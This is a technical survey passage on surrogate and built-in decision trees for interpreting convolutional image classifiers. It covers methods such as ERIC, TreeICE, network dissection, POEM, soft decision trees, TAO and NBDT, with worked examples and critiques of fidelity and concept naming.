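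Take a network that sorts photographs into desert roads, forest roads and streets. Suppose it has four filters with 2-by-2 feature maps, and one photograph produces these values:

| Filter | Feature map | Norm | Threshold | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0, 3, 5, 1 | 9 | 6 | on |
| Grass | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | off |
| Tree trunks | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 5.5 | off |
| Wall | 4, 0, 3, 0 | 7 | 3 | on |

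A tree of depth two might first test the crowd filter. If it is on, the tree tests the grass filter and predicts "forest" if that is on and "street" if it is off. If the crowd filter is off, the tree tests the tree-trunk filter and predicts "forest" or "desert". Our photograph has a crowd and no grass, so the tree predicts "street".

One of the rules that ERIC extracted from a real network is "crowd and no grass, so street". The rule is a poor description of streets in general, but Townsend and colleagues point out that it is reasonable for a network trained on only three kinds of road. It may still omit something the network relied on. In our example, the wall filter was well above its threshold, but the tree never tests it.

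Binarisation also discards information. A grass norm of 3.9 and a norm of 0 both count as "off", although the first is almost at the threshold and would affect the network's fully connected layers differently. The average can also be a poor threshold, because one large norm raises it. If a filter's norm is 0 on eight images, 10 on the ninth and 100 on the tenth, the average is 11. The ninth image then counts as "off", even if it contains a small or distant instance of the filter's pattern.

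### How closely ERIC's rules follow the network

Townsend and colleagues took five kinds of road scene from Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes, and trained a separate VGG-16 on each of the ten possible sets of three. They tried trees of depth one to five on each convolutional layer from the eighth to the thirteenth. Deeper trees and higher layers generally gave better accuracy and fidelity, and trees of depth five on the top layer, the thirteenth, did best. With these settings, the rules were on average 9.5 points less accurate than the networks on test images, but the gap varied widely.

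Townsend and colleagues show fidelity in graphs rather than tables, but the accuracies of the tree and the network set limits on it, as with the gradient-based trees. Fidelity is at most 100% minus the difference between the two accuracies, and at least their sum minus 100%.

| Classes | Network accuracy (%) | Rules' accuracy (%) | Number of rules | Possible fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7 | 90.3 | 25 | 85.0–95.6 |
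| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5 | 81.4 | 36 | 62.9–99.9 |
| Forest, highway, street | 87.1 | 71.6 | 34 | 58.7–84.5 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9 | 69.6 | 33 | 60.5–78.7 |

On the first set, 25 rules using at most 33 of the layer's 512 filters reproduce most of what the network does. On the last set, the rules disagree with the network on more than a fifth of images. In the second row, the rules and the network are almost equally accurate but could still disagree on more than a third of the images.

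Townsend and colleagues also show three photographs on which the rules and the network made the same mistake. In one, both classified a forest road as a desert road. The rule for "desert" requires grass and the absence of several tree patterns, and the photograph has grass by the road but few trees. People want this sort of diagnosis from a surrogate tree, but three chosen examples can't show how often it works.

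ERIC can also describe several layers at once. One set of rules predicts the class from the thirteenth layer's filters, another predicts those filters from the twelfth layer's, and so on. Accuracy fell as Townsend and colleagues added layers, and the number of conditions grew exponentially, even with a stricter stopping rule. Errors can accumulate from layer to layer. If a rule has four conditions, and the rules for the layer below predict each one correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, all four are correct 81% of the time.

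*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which, instead of fitting a tree, passes a similar table of on/off filters to an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions.

### Concepts as directions in activation space

ERIC assumes that each filter represents one thing. If a pattern such as "wheel" is spread over several filters, a test on any one of them will miss part of it. An alternative is to look for a combination of filters, usually with a linear classifier. The classifier gives each activation a weight and labels the input "wheel" if the weighted sum passes a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector. Moving the activations in that direction raises the classifier's score for "wheel".

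In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu trained a linear classifier for each concept on the hidden activations of ResNet50. The concepts came from BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and colours. About 200 concepts had the 1,000 examples they required. They used equal numbers of images with and without each concept, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and dropped classifiers below 75%.

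They then retrained ResNet50's last layer on everyday photographs and ran the concept classifiers on each photograph. The tree received one on/off value per concept, along with the network's label. With four classes (flower, dog, car and person), a tree of depth five had a fidelity of 91.3%. It predicted "car" if the value for wheel was on, and "person" if the value for eyebrow was on and the value for wheel was off.

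There are two reasons to doubt this plausible account of how the network recognises cars. The first is that a concept classifier may not detect the concept it is named after. Most wheels in photographs are attached to vehicles, so a classifier can do well on "wheel" by detecting vehicles in general. The tree's rule would then be that anything that looks like a vehicle is a car.

The second is that a linear classifier shows what information the activations contain, but the network may not use all of it. The best trees used activations from the third of ResNet50's four main blocks. Those activations may contain information about wheels that has no effect on the label. One could test this by removing the wheel direction from the activations and rerunning the rest of the network, but Chyung, Tsang and Liu do not report such a test.

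### Concepts without names

Labelled collections such as BRODEN limit the tree to concepts that somebody thought of marking. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, take their concepts from the network's own activations instead. Their system, TreeICE, collects the activations of ResNet50's last convolutional layer in a large table *A*, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each filter. It then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is close to *A*:

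*A* ≈ *S* × *D*

Each row of *D* is a concept, expressed as a pattern over the filters. *S* records how much of each concept is present at each position. With three filters, for example, one concept might be (2, 1, 0) and another (0, 1, 3). A position with activations (4, 3, 3) consists of twice the first concept plus once the second, so its scores are 2 and 1. TreeICE averages the scores over all positions in an image, and the tree uses these averages as graded features. The concepts have no names. Each node of the tree shows five images in which its concept is strong, with the relevant areas highlighted, and the reader has to work out what the concept is, such as a yellow body.

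Mutahar and Miller used photographs from CUB-200-2011 to compare the tree with a linear surrogate that uses the same concepts. They varied the number of bird species from 4 to 14 and the number of concepts from 5 to 30, and kept the tree at depth ten. The tree's fidelity averaged 78.7%, and the linear surrogate's averaged 88.9%.

The linear surrogate has an advantage because ResNet50's last step is already linear. The network averages each feature map and computes its class scores as weighted sums of the averages. Suppose a class gives the three filters above weights of 1, 0 and 1. An image with average activations (4, 3, 3) then scores 7. The same weights can be converted into a weight of 2 for the first concept and 3 for the second. The image contains these concepts in amounts 2 and 1, so its score is again 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. Because the linear surrogate takes its weights from the network,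 its only error comes from what the two small tables fail to capture. The tree has to approximate the weighted sum with a series of thresholds. With only five concepts, however, the tree was sometimes more faithful. The linear surrogate's fidelity fell as low as 20%, while the tree's stayed above 50%. The small tables had probably lost too much information for the network's weights to give accurate scores, whereas the tree could learn new thresholds for what remained.

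People nevertheless predicted the network's labels better with trees than with linear explanations. Mutahar and Miller showed 70 participants photographs of birds and asked them which of four species the network would choose. Half of the participants had shallow trees and half had linear explanations. The tree group answered correctly 74.7% of the time and the linear group 62.8%. The tree group was also more confident, but the groups' trust in the system did not differ significantly. The network was right on about 98% of images in the computational experiments, so predicting its label was nearly the same task as identifying the bird. The study therefore shows that people can classify birds more easily with a tree than with a list of weights, but it gives little evidence that they understood where the network goes wrong.

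ACDTE, the system in *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs* (Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr, 2021), also finds concepts automatically, but it builds a new tree for each image it explains. It takes a random sample of 1,000 images and keeps the 100 whose activations are most similar to those of the image being explained. A second network cuts these 100 images into segments, such as a patch of sea or a bed, and ACDTE groups segments that produce similar activations. Each group becomes a concept, and ACDTE trains a linear classifier to detect it. It then records which concepts the classifiers detect in each of the 100 images and fits a tree to predict the CNN's labels from these on/off lists.

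According to one of the decision trees, ResNet50 labelled a photograph "coast" because it contains a mountain and sea. The decision tree also predicts that the label would have been "snowy mountain" if the photograph had contained a mountain and a tree but no sea. Someone could check this prediction by editing the photograph, which makes it more useful than a list of concepts.

Elshawi and colleagues tested ACDTE on 1,000 photographs from 30 kinds of scene. At depth ten, fidelity was 0.87 on the F1 measure, which combines two kinds of error and is often close to plain accuracy. However, they calculated this on the same 100 images they used to train each tree, and a tree that deep has room to give each image its own leaf. On the photograph being explained, which was not among the 100, the tree gave the network's label 91% of the time. This figure is more informative, but it is still hard to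 interpret without a baseline, because the 100 most similar images may mostly have the same label anyway.

Elshawi and colleagues also removed the ten concepts with the most tightly grouped segments, which they regard as the most important. The trees' agreement with the network on their training images fell from 92.4% to 75.3%. So these concepts helped the trees match the network, but the remaining concepts could make up for much of their loss. Trees built from quite different lists of concepts can agree with the network fairly often, and those lists can't all be the reasons for the network's predictions.

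### Naming filters by overlap

A tree over single filters needs some other source of names. In ERIC, a person names each filter by looking at the ten training images that activate it most and deciding what they have in common. Some filters were easy to name, such as one that responded to cars and another that responded to crowds. Others were harder. Townsend and colleagues called one filter "grey" because several of its images had large grey areas, and labelled another "TreesMisc" after finding a lake in one image and planks of wood in another.

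Network dissection automates the job. It runs a collection of images with marked concepts, such as BRODEN, through the network and finds the places where a filter's activation is in its top 1%. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and measures how well these places overlap with each marked concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both the active region and the concept / area in either

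The filter takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is at least some minimum, commonly 0.04. This minimum is low. Suppose a filter is highly active on 100 pixels, buses cover 400 pixels, and the two share 20. The IoU is 20 / 480, or just under 0.042, so the filter can be called "bus" even though 80% of its active area is outside the buses.

In *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Lin and colleagues use network dissection in their system CNN2DT. They cut the network in two and fit a tree to the upper part, so the tree receives graded filter activations and predicts the network's label. A test in the tree might be "filter 28 is at most 46.56", and dissection then replaces the filter's number with a word such as "muzzle". For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tree's fidelity was 75%.

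| Method | Source of concepts | Tree receives | Network and data | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept classifiers | Labels in BRODEN | On/off values | ResNet50, 4 classes of photograph | 91.3% at depth 5 |
| TreeICE | Factorised activations | Graded scores | ResNet50, 4 to 14 bird species | 78.7% at depth 10 |
| ACDTE | Grouped image segments | On/off values | ResNet50, 30 kinds of scene | 0.87 (F1) at depth 10, on the tree's own training images |
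| CNN2DT | Filters named by overlap | Graded activations | VGG-16, 10 classes of photograph | 75% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these figures. The highest figure comes from the easiest task, distinguishing four classes that look nothing alike.

Mutahar and Miller also note that the structure of CNN2DT's trees was unstable when the number of training images changed. This is a familiar weakness of greedy algorithms. If splitting on a "wheel" filter has a gain of 0.210 and splitting on a "windscreen" filter has a gain of 0.209, a few extra images can reverse the order. The tree then starts with a different test, and everything below it may change. Both trees might agree with the network equally often, but a reader would conclude from one that the network looks for wheels and from the other that it looks for windscreens.

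### When the name is wrong

Fidelity doesn't measure whether the names in a tree are correct, because the names aren't used to calculate it. If we replaced "crowd" with "bananas" throughout the tree for road scenes, the tree would label every photograph as it did before, so its fidelity would be unchanged even though its explanation would no longer make sense.

Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2023), in *POEM*, show that this happens in practice. They did not have the code for CNN2DT, so they wrote their own version and applied it to a ResNet-18 that distinguished kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms, and to a VGG-16 that distinguished coffee shops from restaurants. Network dissection labelled filters in the first network "bus", "airplane" and "horse", and filters in the second "toilet". None of the photographs they show for "bus" or "toilet" contains either object. Some of the "toilet" photographs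 show coffee cups, and Dadvar and colleagues suggest that the same filters respond to both.

The mistake comes from naming filters using one set of images and applying the names to another. "Toilet" may have been the best match in BRODEN for a filter that responds to pale, rounded containers of liquid, but in images of coffee shops the same filter would respond to cups.

A plausible filter name is more dangerous than an absurd one because it doesn't alert the reader. Dadvar and colleagues found photographs in which the "sofa" filter was highly active although there was no sofa, or was active in the wrong place. A reader who sees "sofa, so living room" has no reason to suspect either error. Across all the concepts, only 7% of the area that mattered most to the first network's prediction, measured filter by filter, was on the named object, compared with 12% for the second network.

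They also measured how often an image that satisfied a rule's conditions received the label that the rule predicted. For the first network, the average was 94% with the names from their version of CNN2DT and 91% with those from their own system, POEM, so the rules with the worse names predicted the network's label slightly more reliably. Agreement was not uniformly better with the worse names, since POEM's rules were shorter and, as a set, gave more information about the network's predictions. But measuring agreement clearly did not reveal that the names were bad.

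POEM names the filters with the photographs that the network actually classifies, which a second network has divided into objects, parts, materials and colours. It says that a sofa contributed to a prediction only if three conditions hold:

- The photograph contains a sofa.
- A filter named "sofa" has some of the highest values of gradient times activation in the photograph.
- At least half of the filter's important area is on the sofa.

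The average overlap rose to 67% for the first network and 75% for the second. The third condition excludes any overlap below 50%, which makes this improvement less impressive. CNN2DT's low figures are therefore stronger evidence that the problem exists than POEM's high figures are that it has been solved. Under the second condition, POEM takes the gradient for the class that the network predicted, so the tree's inputs already depend on the answer that the tree is supposed to reproduce.

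Better images do not help if a filter has no single meaning. *Net2Vec* (2018) examines how fully and how exclusively a single filter encodes a concept. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes work that gives filters compound names, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which match the filters' active regions better than single words do. Such names would describe a tree's tests more accurately, but four or five in a row would be hard to read.

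*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) analyses methods that learn named concepts from a trained network's features, and proves that the concept labels can contain errors as long as the errors are not systematically correlated with those features. A classifier can still learn the right direction for wheels if the people labelling them miss some at random, but it will learn to detect roads if they mark every road as containing a wheel. The second kind of error is the natural one, since wheels and roads tend to appear together.

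The most direct way to check a filter's name is to edit the photograph. If a filter called "sofa" stays active after someone paints over the sofa, the name is wrong. If the filter becomes inactive but the network still classifies the image as "living room", the name may be right, but the tree's explanation of the classification is doubtful. Dadvar and colleagues suggest tests of this kind as future work.

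### Trees that make the decision themselves

In several systems from 2026, a tree makes the decision itself, using learned concepts. Most of these systems build on the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "red beak", and then predicts the label from the concepts alone. The second stage is often a small network or a weighted sum, but it can also be a tree. The tree then has no separate network whose labels it must match, so fidelity doesn't apply. The remaining questions are whether the tree is accurate and whether each learned concept matches its name.

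*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and then extracts compact explanations from them. Its predictor outperformed sparse weighted sums of concepts. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses a single tree of depth eight over on/off concepts for the birds in CUB-200. The tree provided explained decisions for only 57% of the data, and an opaque model that works directly from the image handled the rest. Together, they matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with graded concepts and a second stage of 60,000 parameters.

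*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots. A fixed image encoder and a small learned layer turn the camera image into scores for statements such as "bread inside microwave", and a tree of depth at most seven uses these scores to choose the next action. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, provided the concept labels for training. The tree learned from an expert's actions, so it replaces a network's decision rather than explaining one.

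Wen and colleagues measured how much of a task the robot's plan completed before its first wrong choice. They compared the tree with a weighted sum over the same concepts, and both methods received scores from the current and previous steps. The tree was better at heating bread (85% against 80%), preparing a cola (95% against 87%) and brewing coffee (37% against 18%). It was slightly worse at the easiest task, putting away fruit and snacks (95% against 100%).

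In one failure, the bread was already in the microwave, but the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave. When Wen and colleagues changed only this score to 1, the tree correctly chose to close the door. The path showed which test had gone wrong, and because the tree makes the decision, that test was certainly the cause. The tree does not explain why the score was 0.555, since that number came from the neural layers underneath.

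## Trees trained to copy the network or to replace its last layers

Part of the gap between a tree and a convolutional network comes from the ordinary tree's design. Each test uses one feature and sends the image down one branch, and CART chooses the tests greedily. Researchers can change any of these three design choices, and they can also replace the network's last layers with a tree that makes the prediction itself.

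### Learning from scores instead of labels

The simplest change is to train the tree on the network's scores for every class instead of a single label, which gives it more to learn from. If a network scores a photograph 9 for dog, 8 for cat and −4 for car, the label is just "dog", but the scores also show that "cat" came close and "car" did not. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, fitted CART trees to the scores of a convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each tree predicts all ten scores at once from the pixels, and its answer is the digit with the highest predicted score.

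The network was 99.25% accurate. On MNIST and a board-game dataset, the trees were about 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on the true labels. Liu and colleagues stopped at depth ten because they considered deeper trees too hard to follow. However, these trees still split on single pixels and have the drawbacks of that approach.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tests as well. Each inner node *i* has a learned filter **w**ᵢ that covers the whole image, unlike the small filters of a convolutional layer. The node multiplies each pixel by the matching weight, adds up the products, and sends the image to the right with probability

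*p*ᵢ(**x**) = σ(β(**x**·**w**ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant *b*ᵢ shifts the threshold, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, such as 95% for "3" and 5% for "8".

Because all of these quantities vary smoothly, gradient descent can train every node at once. For an image with target probabilities *T*ₖ, training minimises

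*L*(**x**) = −Σ *P*ₗ(**x**) Σ *T*ₖ log *Q*ₗₖ

The outer sum runs over the leaves and the inner one over the classes. *P*ₗ is the probability of reaching leaf *l*, and *Q*ₗₖ is the probability that this leaf gives to class *k*. The loss therefore depends mainly on how closely the leaves that the image is likely to reach match the target. The paper's formula has another logarithm around the sum, which must be a mistake because the sum is never positive. The targets combine the true labels with the network's predictions.

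Training also includes a penalty that encourages each node to send half of its images each way. Without it, some nodes sent almost everything to one side and stopped learning. Frosst and Hinton halve the penalty at each level down, since an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom of the tree.

On MNIST, a soft tree of depth eight reached 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the true labels alone, and 96.76% when it also learned from a convolutional network, which itself reached 99.21%. Learning from the network closed about half the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network. These accuracies imply that the tree's fidelity, the share of images on which it agreed with the network, was between 96.0% and 97.6%.

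### One leaf or all of them

A soft tree can predict in two ways. It can use only the leaf with the highest path probability, or it can average the class probabilities of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. Take a tree with four leaves, each certain of one digit:

| Leaf | Side of the root | Path probability | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0.30 | 3 |
| B | left | 0.30 | 3 |
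| C | right | 0.36 | 8 |
| D | right | 0.04 | 5 |

The most probable leaf is C, so the first method predicts "8". Averaging predicts "3" instead, with a probability of 0.60. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate, which makes sense because it keeps the evidence from close decisions. But they use the most probable leaf, because explaining an averaged prediction requires covering every filter in the tree. A tree of depth eight has 255 filters, compared with eight on a single path, and each further level roughly doubles the total.

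Even a single path can be awkward to explain. In the example, the root assigns 0.60 to the left side and 0.40 to the right, yet the chosen leaf is on the right. *Rectified Decision Trees* argues that a soft tree is closer to a tree-shaped network and much harder to interpret than a standard tree. This criticism applies most strongly when the prediction is an average over the leaves. If the tree uses only the most probable leaf, the explanation is one path, though the tree has to compute the others to find it.

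Some of the filters are easy to understand. One node in a small MNIST tree separates 3s from 8s by whether there is ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. This works because MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, unlike the objects in ordinary photographs.

Frosst and Hinton write that the tree copies the network's input-output behaviour but "works in a completely different way", and they do not present it as an account of the network's reasoning. The 3-and-8 filter shows how the tree, but not necessarily the network, tells the two digits apart.

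### Putting a tree on top of the convolutional layers

Hada and colleagues keep the network's convolutional layers, *F*, and replace the fully connected layers, *g*, with a decision tree, *T*. The original network computes *g*(*F*(**x**)). The tree receives the same activations, *F*(**x**), and learns to perform the function of *g*.

Its tests are oblique, meaning that each compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. For example, a node might calculate 2 × wheel + 1 × windscreen − 3 × beak and send the image down the right-hand branch if the result is positive. One such test can replace many tests on single features. The inputs are also more detailed than those of most trees over filters, because each filter contributes a separate activation for every position in its feature map.

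In the usual teacher-student set-up, the teacher network supplies the labels. Hada and colleagues used the true labels instead, arguing that this was equivalent because their networks made almost no errors on the training images. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) extended the method in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* and used the network's own outputs. This is safer when the network makes more training errors, because the tree should copy those too.

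### Tree alternating optimisation

Good oblique trees are hard to train. Older algorithms adjust one weight at a time and tend to get stuck at poor solutions, so their trees are often no better than ordinary ones. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018) introduced tree alternating optimisation (TAO) in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*. TAO starts from a tree of fixed shape, often with random weights, and repeatedly improves the whole tree, working from the leaves up to the root.

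A leaf takes the most common label among the images that reach it. For an inner node, the algorithm holds the rest of the tree fixed and asks what would happen to each image on either side:

| Image | Correct label | Answer if sent left | Answer if sent right | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | left |
| 2 | dog | cat | dog | right |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | either |
| 4 | dog | cat | bird | either |

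The node cannot change whether the tree gets images 3 and 4 right, so the algorithm ignores them. The other images form a two-class problem, "left" or "right", which the algorithm solves approximately with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Nodes at the same depth receive different images, so the algorithm can update them in parallel. When it reaches the root, it starts again from the leaves.

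Unlike CART, TAO can revise an early split to take account of what the lower nodes do with the images. If TAO accepts only updates that help, the training objective never gets worse. But it may still stop at a tree that no single step can improve, even though a better one exists.

The objective is the tree's classification error plus an L1 penalty:

Σ error(*y*ₙ, *T*(**z**ₙ)) + λ Σ ‖**w**ᵢ‖₁

Here **z**ₙ holds the activations for image *n*, and **w**ᵢ holds the weights at node *i*. The penalty sets many of the weights to zero, so each test uses fewer activations. If all of a node's weights are zero, the node sends every image the same way, and the algorithm can delete it. So a larger λ gives simpler tests and a smaller tree.

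This penalty has less effect on nodes that receive more images. The error at each node is summed over the images that reach it, which might be 60,000 at the root and 6,000 at a node lower down. With the same λ for both, the penalty per image is ten times weaker at the root, so the root keeps more weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán correct this by multiplying each node's penalty by *N*ᵅ, where *N* is the number of images that reach the node. Setting α to 1 gives every node the same penalty per image. The root used 341 activations in a tree with α = −0.25 and 122 in a tree with α = 1 and a smaller λ. The second tree also had a lower test error (11.7% against 13.0%).

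### Tree size and error

Hada and colleagues tested the method on a VGG-16 network they had adapted to 16 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's top convolutional layer produces 8,192 activations per image.

| Classifier on the VGG-16 activations | Nodes | Activations used | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fully connected layers | – | 8,192 | 0.2 | 6.79 |
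| Oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 0 | 7.62 |
| Oblique tree, λ = 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 0 | 7.90 |
| Oblique tree, λ = 33 | 31 | 408 | 1.79 | 9.56 |
| CART tree | 1,381 | 619 | 1.97 | 21.2 |

The tree chosen to represent the network, trained with λ = 1, has 19 tests and 20 leaves, and its test error is only 1.1 points above the network's. The CART tree has 690 tests and makes about three times as many errors as the network.

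The oblique tree looks simpler than it is because it has few nodes. Its 19 tests use 1,366 activations between them, so the average test adds up at least 72. Even with λ = 33, the average is at least 27. A person can see the tree's shape at a glance but cannot work through one of its tests by hand, as they could with a test such as "is there a wheel?".

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Their best tree had 11 tests, 12 leaves and 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 parameters in the fully connected layers it replaced. Its test error was 11.7%, about one point above the network's. They also show that using oblique tests, which combine several activations, reduced the error more than changing the training algorithm did. CART's best tree had an error of 23.4%. When TAO was limited to one activation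 per test, its tree had 4,400 nodes and an error of 21.8%.

They call a tree "approximately functionally equivalent" to the layers it replaces if the two make identical or very similar predictions on the training and test images. They do not require the two to be the same mathematical function, because real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. In practice this standard means high fidelity, with no fixed threshold, and it does not guarantee similar predictions on unusual images.

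Error rates alone don't determine how often a tree agrees with the network. Given the error rates of VGG-16 and the chosen tree, fidelity could be anywhere between 85.3% and 98.9%. Hada and colleagues also compare the predictions class by class and find them almost identical, which suggests that fidelity is near the top of that range. For the Fashion-MNIST tree, the range is about 78% to 99%.

### Testing the tree's reasons on the network

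Hada and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not rely on an activation just because the tree does. They therefore used the VGG-16 tree to predict what would happen if they changed the network's activations, then tested the predictions by running the network's own fully connected layers on the changed activations.

First, they set to zero the 83% of activations that the tree never uses, and the network classified about as well as before. This is good evidence that the tree had found activations sufficient for the task. Large networks contain a lot of redundancy, though, so keeping a random 17% would be a useful comparison.

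Hada and colleagues also tried to use the tree to control the network's output. ReLU activations are never negative, so setting every activation with a negative weight to zero forces a test's sum to be zero or more. Repeating this along a path should send every image to the same leaf. When they also slightly raised the remaining activations on the path, the network gave nearly every image the chosen class, for all 16 classes. Preventing the network from ever choosing a given class was less reliable. These results show that the tree identifies activations that affect the network's output in the right direction, but not that the network combines them in the order of the tree's branches.

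Hada and colleagues also tested whether single activations are the right units. They mixed all the activations together with a rotation, which keeps the same information but spreads it over different numbers. An oblique tree trained without a penalty did equally well on the mixed version, but when they required sparse tests, the error rose to 11.3%. The sparse tree therefore depends on the network's tendency to keep the evidence for a class in small groups of activations.

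The tree with λ = 33 groups container ships and speedboats with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs, all of which tend to appear against sea or sky. It separates goldfish from these classes, probably because the training images show them in bowls. Hada and colleagues infer that the network may rely on backgrounds and could misclassify an eagle standing on a road.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested one of a tree's explanations by editing an image of an oddly shaped bag that LeNet-5 had labelled as a sneaker. The tree's test for separating these two classes uses 32 of the 400 activations, which mostly cover the upper left of the image, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. After they drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified the image as a bag. This is a single example, but editing many images in this way would test a tree's explanations directly.

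### Building the tree from the last layer's weights

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, build a neural-backed decision tree from the network's last layer instead of fitting a separate tree. That layer has one set of weights per class, and the tree takes its tests from these weights. The algorithm groups classes with similar weights, then joins similar groups until it reaches a root. Each inner node's weights are the average of the weights of the classes below it.

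At each node, the tree multiplies the image's features by the weights of the node's children, and a softmax converts the results to probabilities:

*p*(child *j*) = exp(**n**ⱼ·**x**) / Σ exp(**n**꜀·**x**)

Here **n**ⱼ is the weight vector of child *j*, and the sum runs over all the children. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree predicts the class with the highest probability. Wan and colleagues call this soft inference. In hard inference, the tree follows the most probable child at each node.

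Suppose the network gives an image scores of 5 for cat, 1 for dog, 3.3 for car and 3.1 for truck. A node's score is the average of the scores below it, which gives 3.0 for the animals and 3.2 for the vehicles.

| Class | Network's score | Probability of the group | Probability within the group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Car | 3.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
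| Truck | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Hard inference follows the vehicle branch and ends at "car". Soft inference predicts "cat", as the network does, because the clear decision between cat and dog outweighs the close one at the root. Soft inference can still differ from the network. If the scores for car and truck were 4 and 3, it would predict "car", although the network's highest score would still be for "cat".

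The example also shows that the tree needs only the network's class scores, as Wan and colleagues point out. The tree rearranges them into a series of choices and adds no information about the features that produced the scores.

### The tree supervision loss

An ordinary network learns to separate individual classes, not groups such as animals and vehicles, so the decisions near the root may be poor. Wan and colleagues therefore add a tree supervision loss to training:

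β · (error of the network's usual prediction) + ω · (error of the tree's prediction)

Both errors are cross-entropies with the true label. The weight ω starts at zero and rises during training, because the tree makes little sense until the network has learned something about the classes. Training with this loss changes the network's weights so that the groups become easier to tell apart.

The table shows results for ResNet18 on three collections of small photographs, with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

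| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.97 | 75.92 | 64.13 |
| Tree without the loss, soft inference | 94.38 | 61.93 | 45.51 |
| Tree with the loss, soft inference | 94.82 | 77.09 | 63.77 |
| Tree with the loss, hard inference | 94.50 | 74.29 | 61.60 |

The loss makes hardly any difference with ten classes, but adds 15 percentage points of accuracy with 100 classes and 18 with 200. (Wan and colleagues also give 64.23% for the TinyImageNet tree in another table.) On the full ImageNet task, a tree built on EfficientNet, a more accurate network than ResNet18, reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for EfficientNet itself.

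These comparisons use a network trained without the loss, but the loss also improves the network's usual predictions. On CIFAR-100, the retrained ResNet18 reached 76.96% accuracy with its ordinary last layer, almost the same as the tree. On TinyImageNet it reached 66.55%, 2 to 3 points better than the tree, which only matches the network trained without the loss.

A training loss can bring a tree and a convolutional network much closer in accuracy. Without the loss, their accuracies on CIFAR-100 were far enough apart that they must have given different labels to at least 14% of the images. With the loss, their accuracies differ by only 0.13 points. The loss probably also made the tree more faithful to the network, but Wan and colleagues do not report how often the two agree after retraining.

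### What the branches explain

Wan and colleagues name the tree's nodes using WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. A node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal", the nearest category that covers both. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) gives the example of a photograph that passes through "animal", "chordate" and "carnivore" before reaching "dog", and calls the trees as interpretable as ordinary decision trees.

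Category names explain less than the conditions in an ordinary tree, such as a wheel or an eyebrow, which a person can look for in the image. Every dog is a carnivore, a chordate and an animal, so those names add nothing to the answer "dog". *Vehicle Behavior Prediction by Episodic-Memory Implanted NDT (2024)* similarly argues that the path is explainable but the individual decisions along it are not. The probabilities are more useful than the names because they can show, for example, that the network gave a high probability to "animal" but not to any particular animal.

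The names can also be wrong, because the tree groups classes by their weights, not their meaning. Wan and colleagues test a node's name on images of classes that the network never saw in training. For one network, a node named "animal or vehicle" sent 80% to 95% of such images to the correct side. But a network trained on CIFAR-10 sent 88% of seashore photographs, which showed no vehicle, to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, because that node partly detects water. The tree for a less accurate network grouped frogs and cats with aeroplanes.

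In a survey, participants saw three images, each with an explanation but without the final label, and had to work out which one the model had misclassified. With the tree's decisions, 237 of 600 answers were correct, compared with 87 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the prediction. Guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the tree helped only slightly and the saliency maps misled people, although Wan and colleagues emphasise that the tree did nearly three times as well. The tree was at a disadvantage because participants could not see its last decision, where about 37% of its errors occur.

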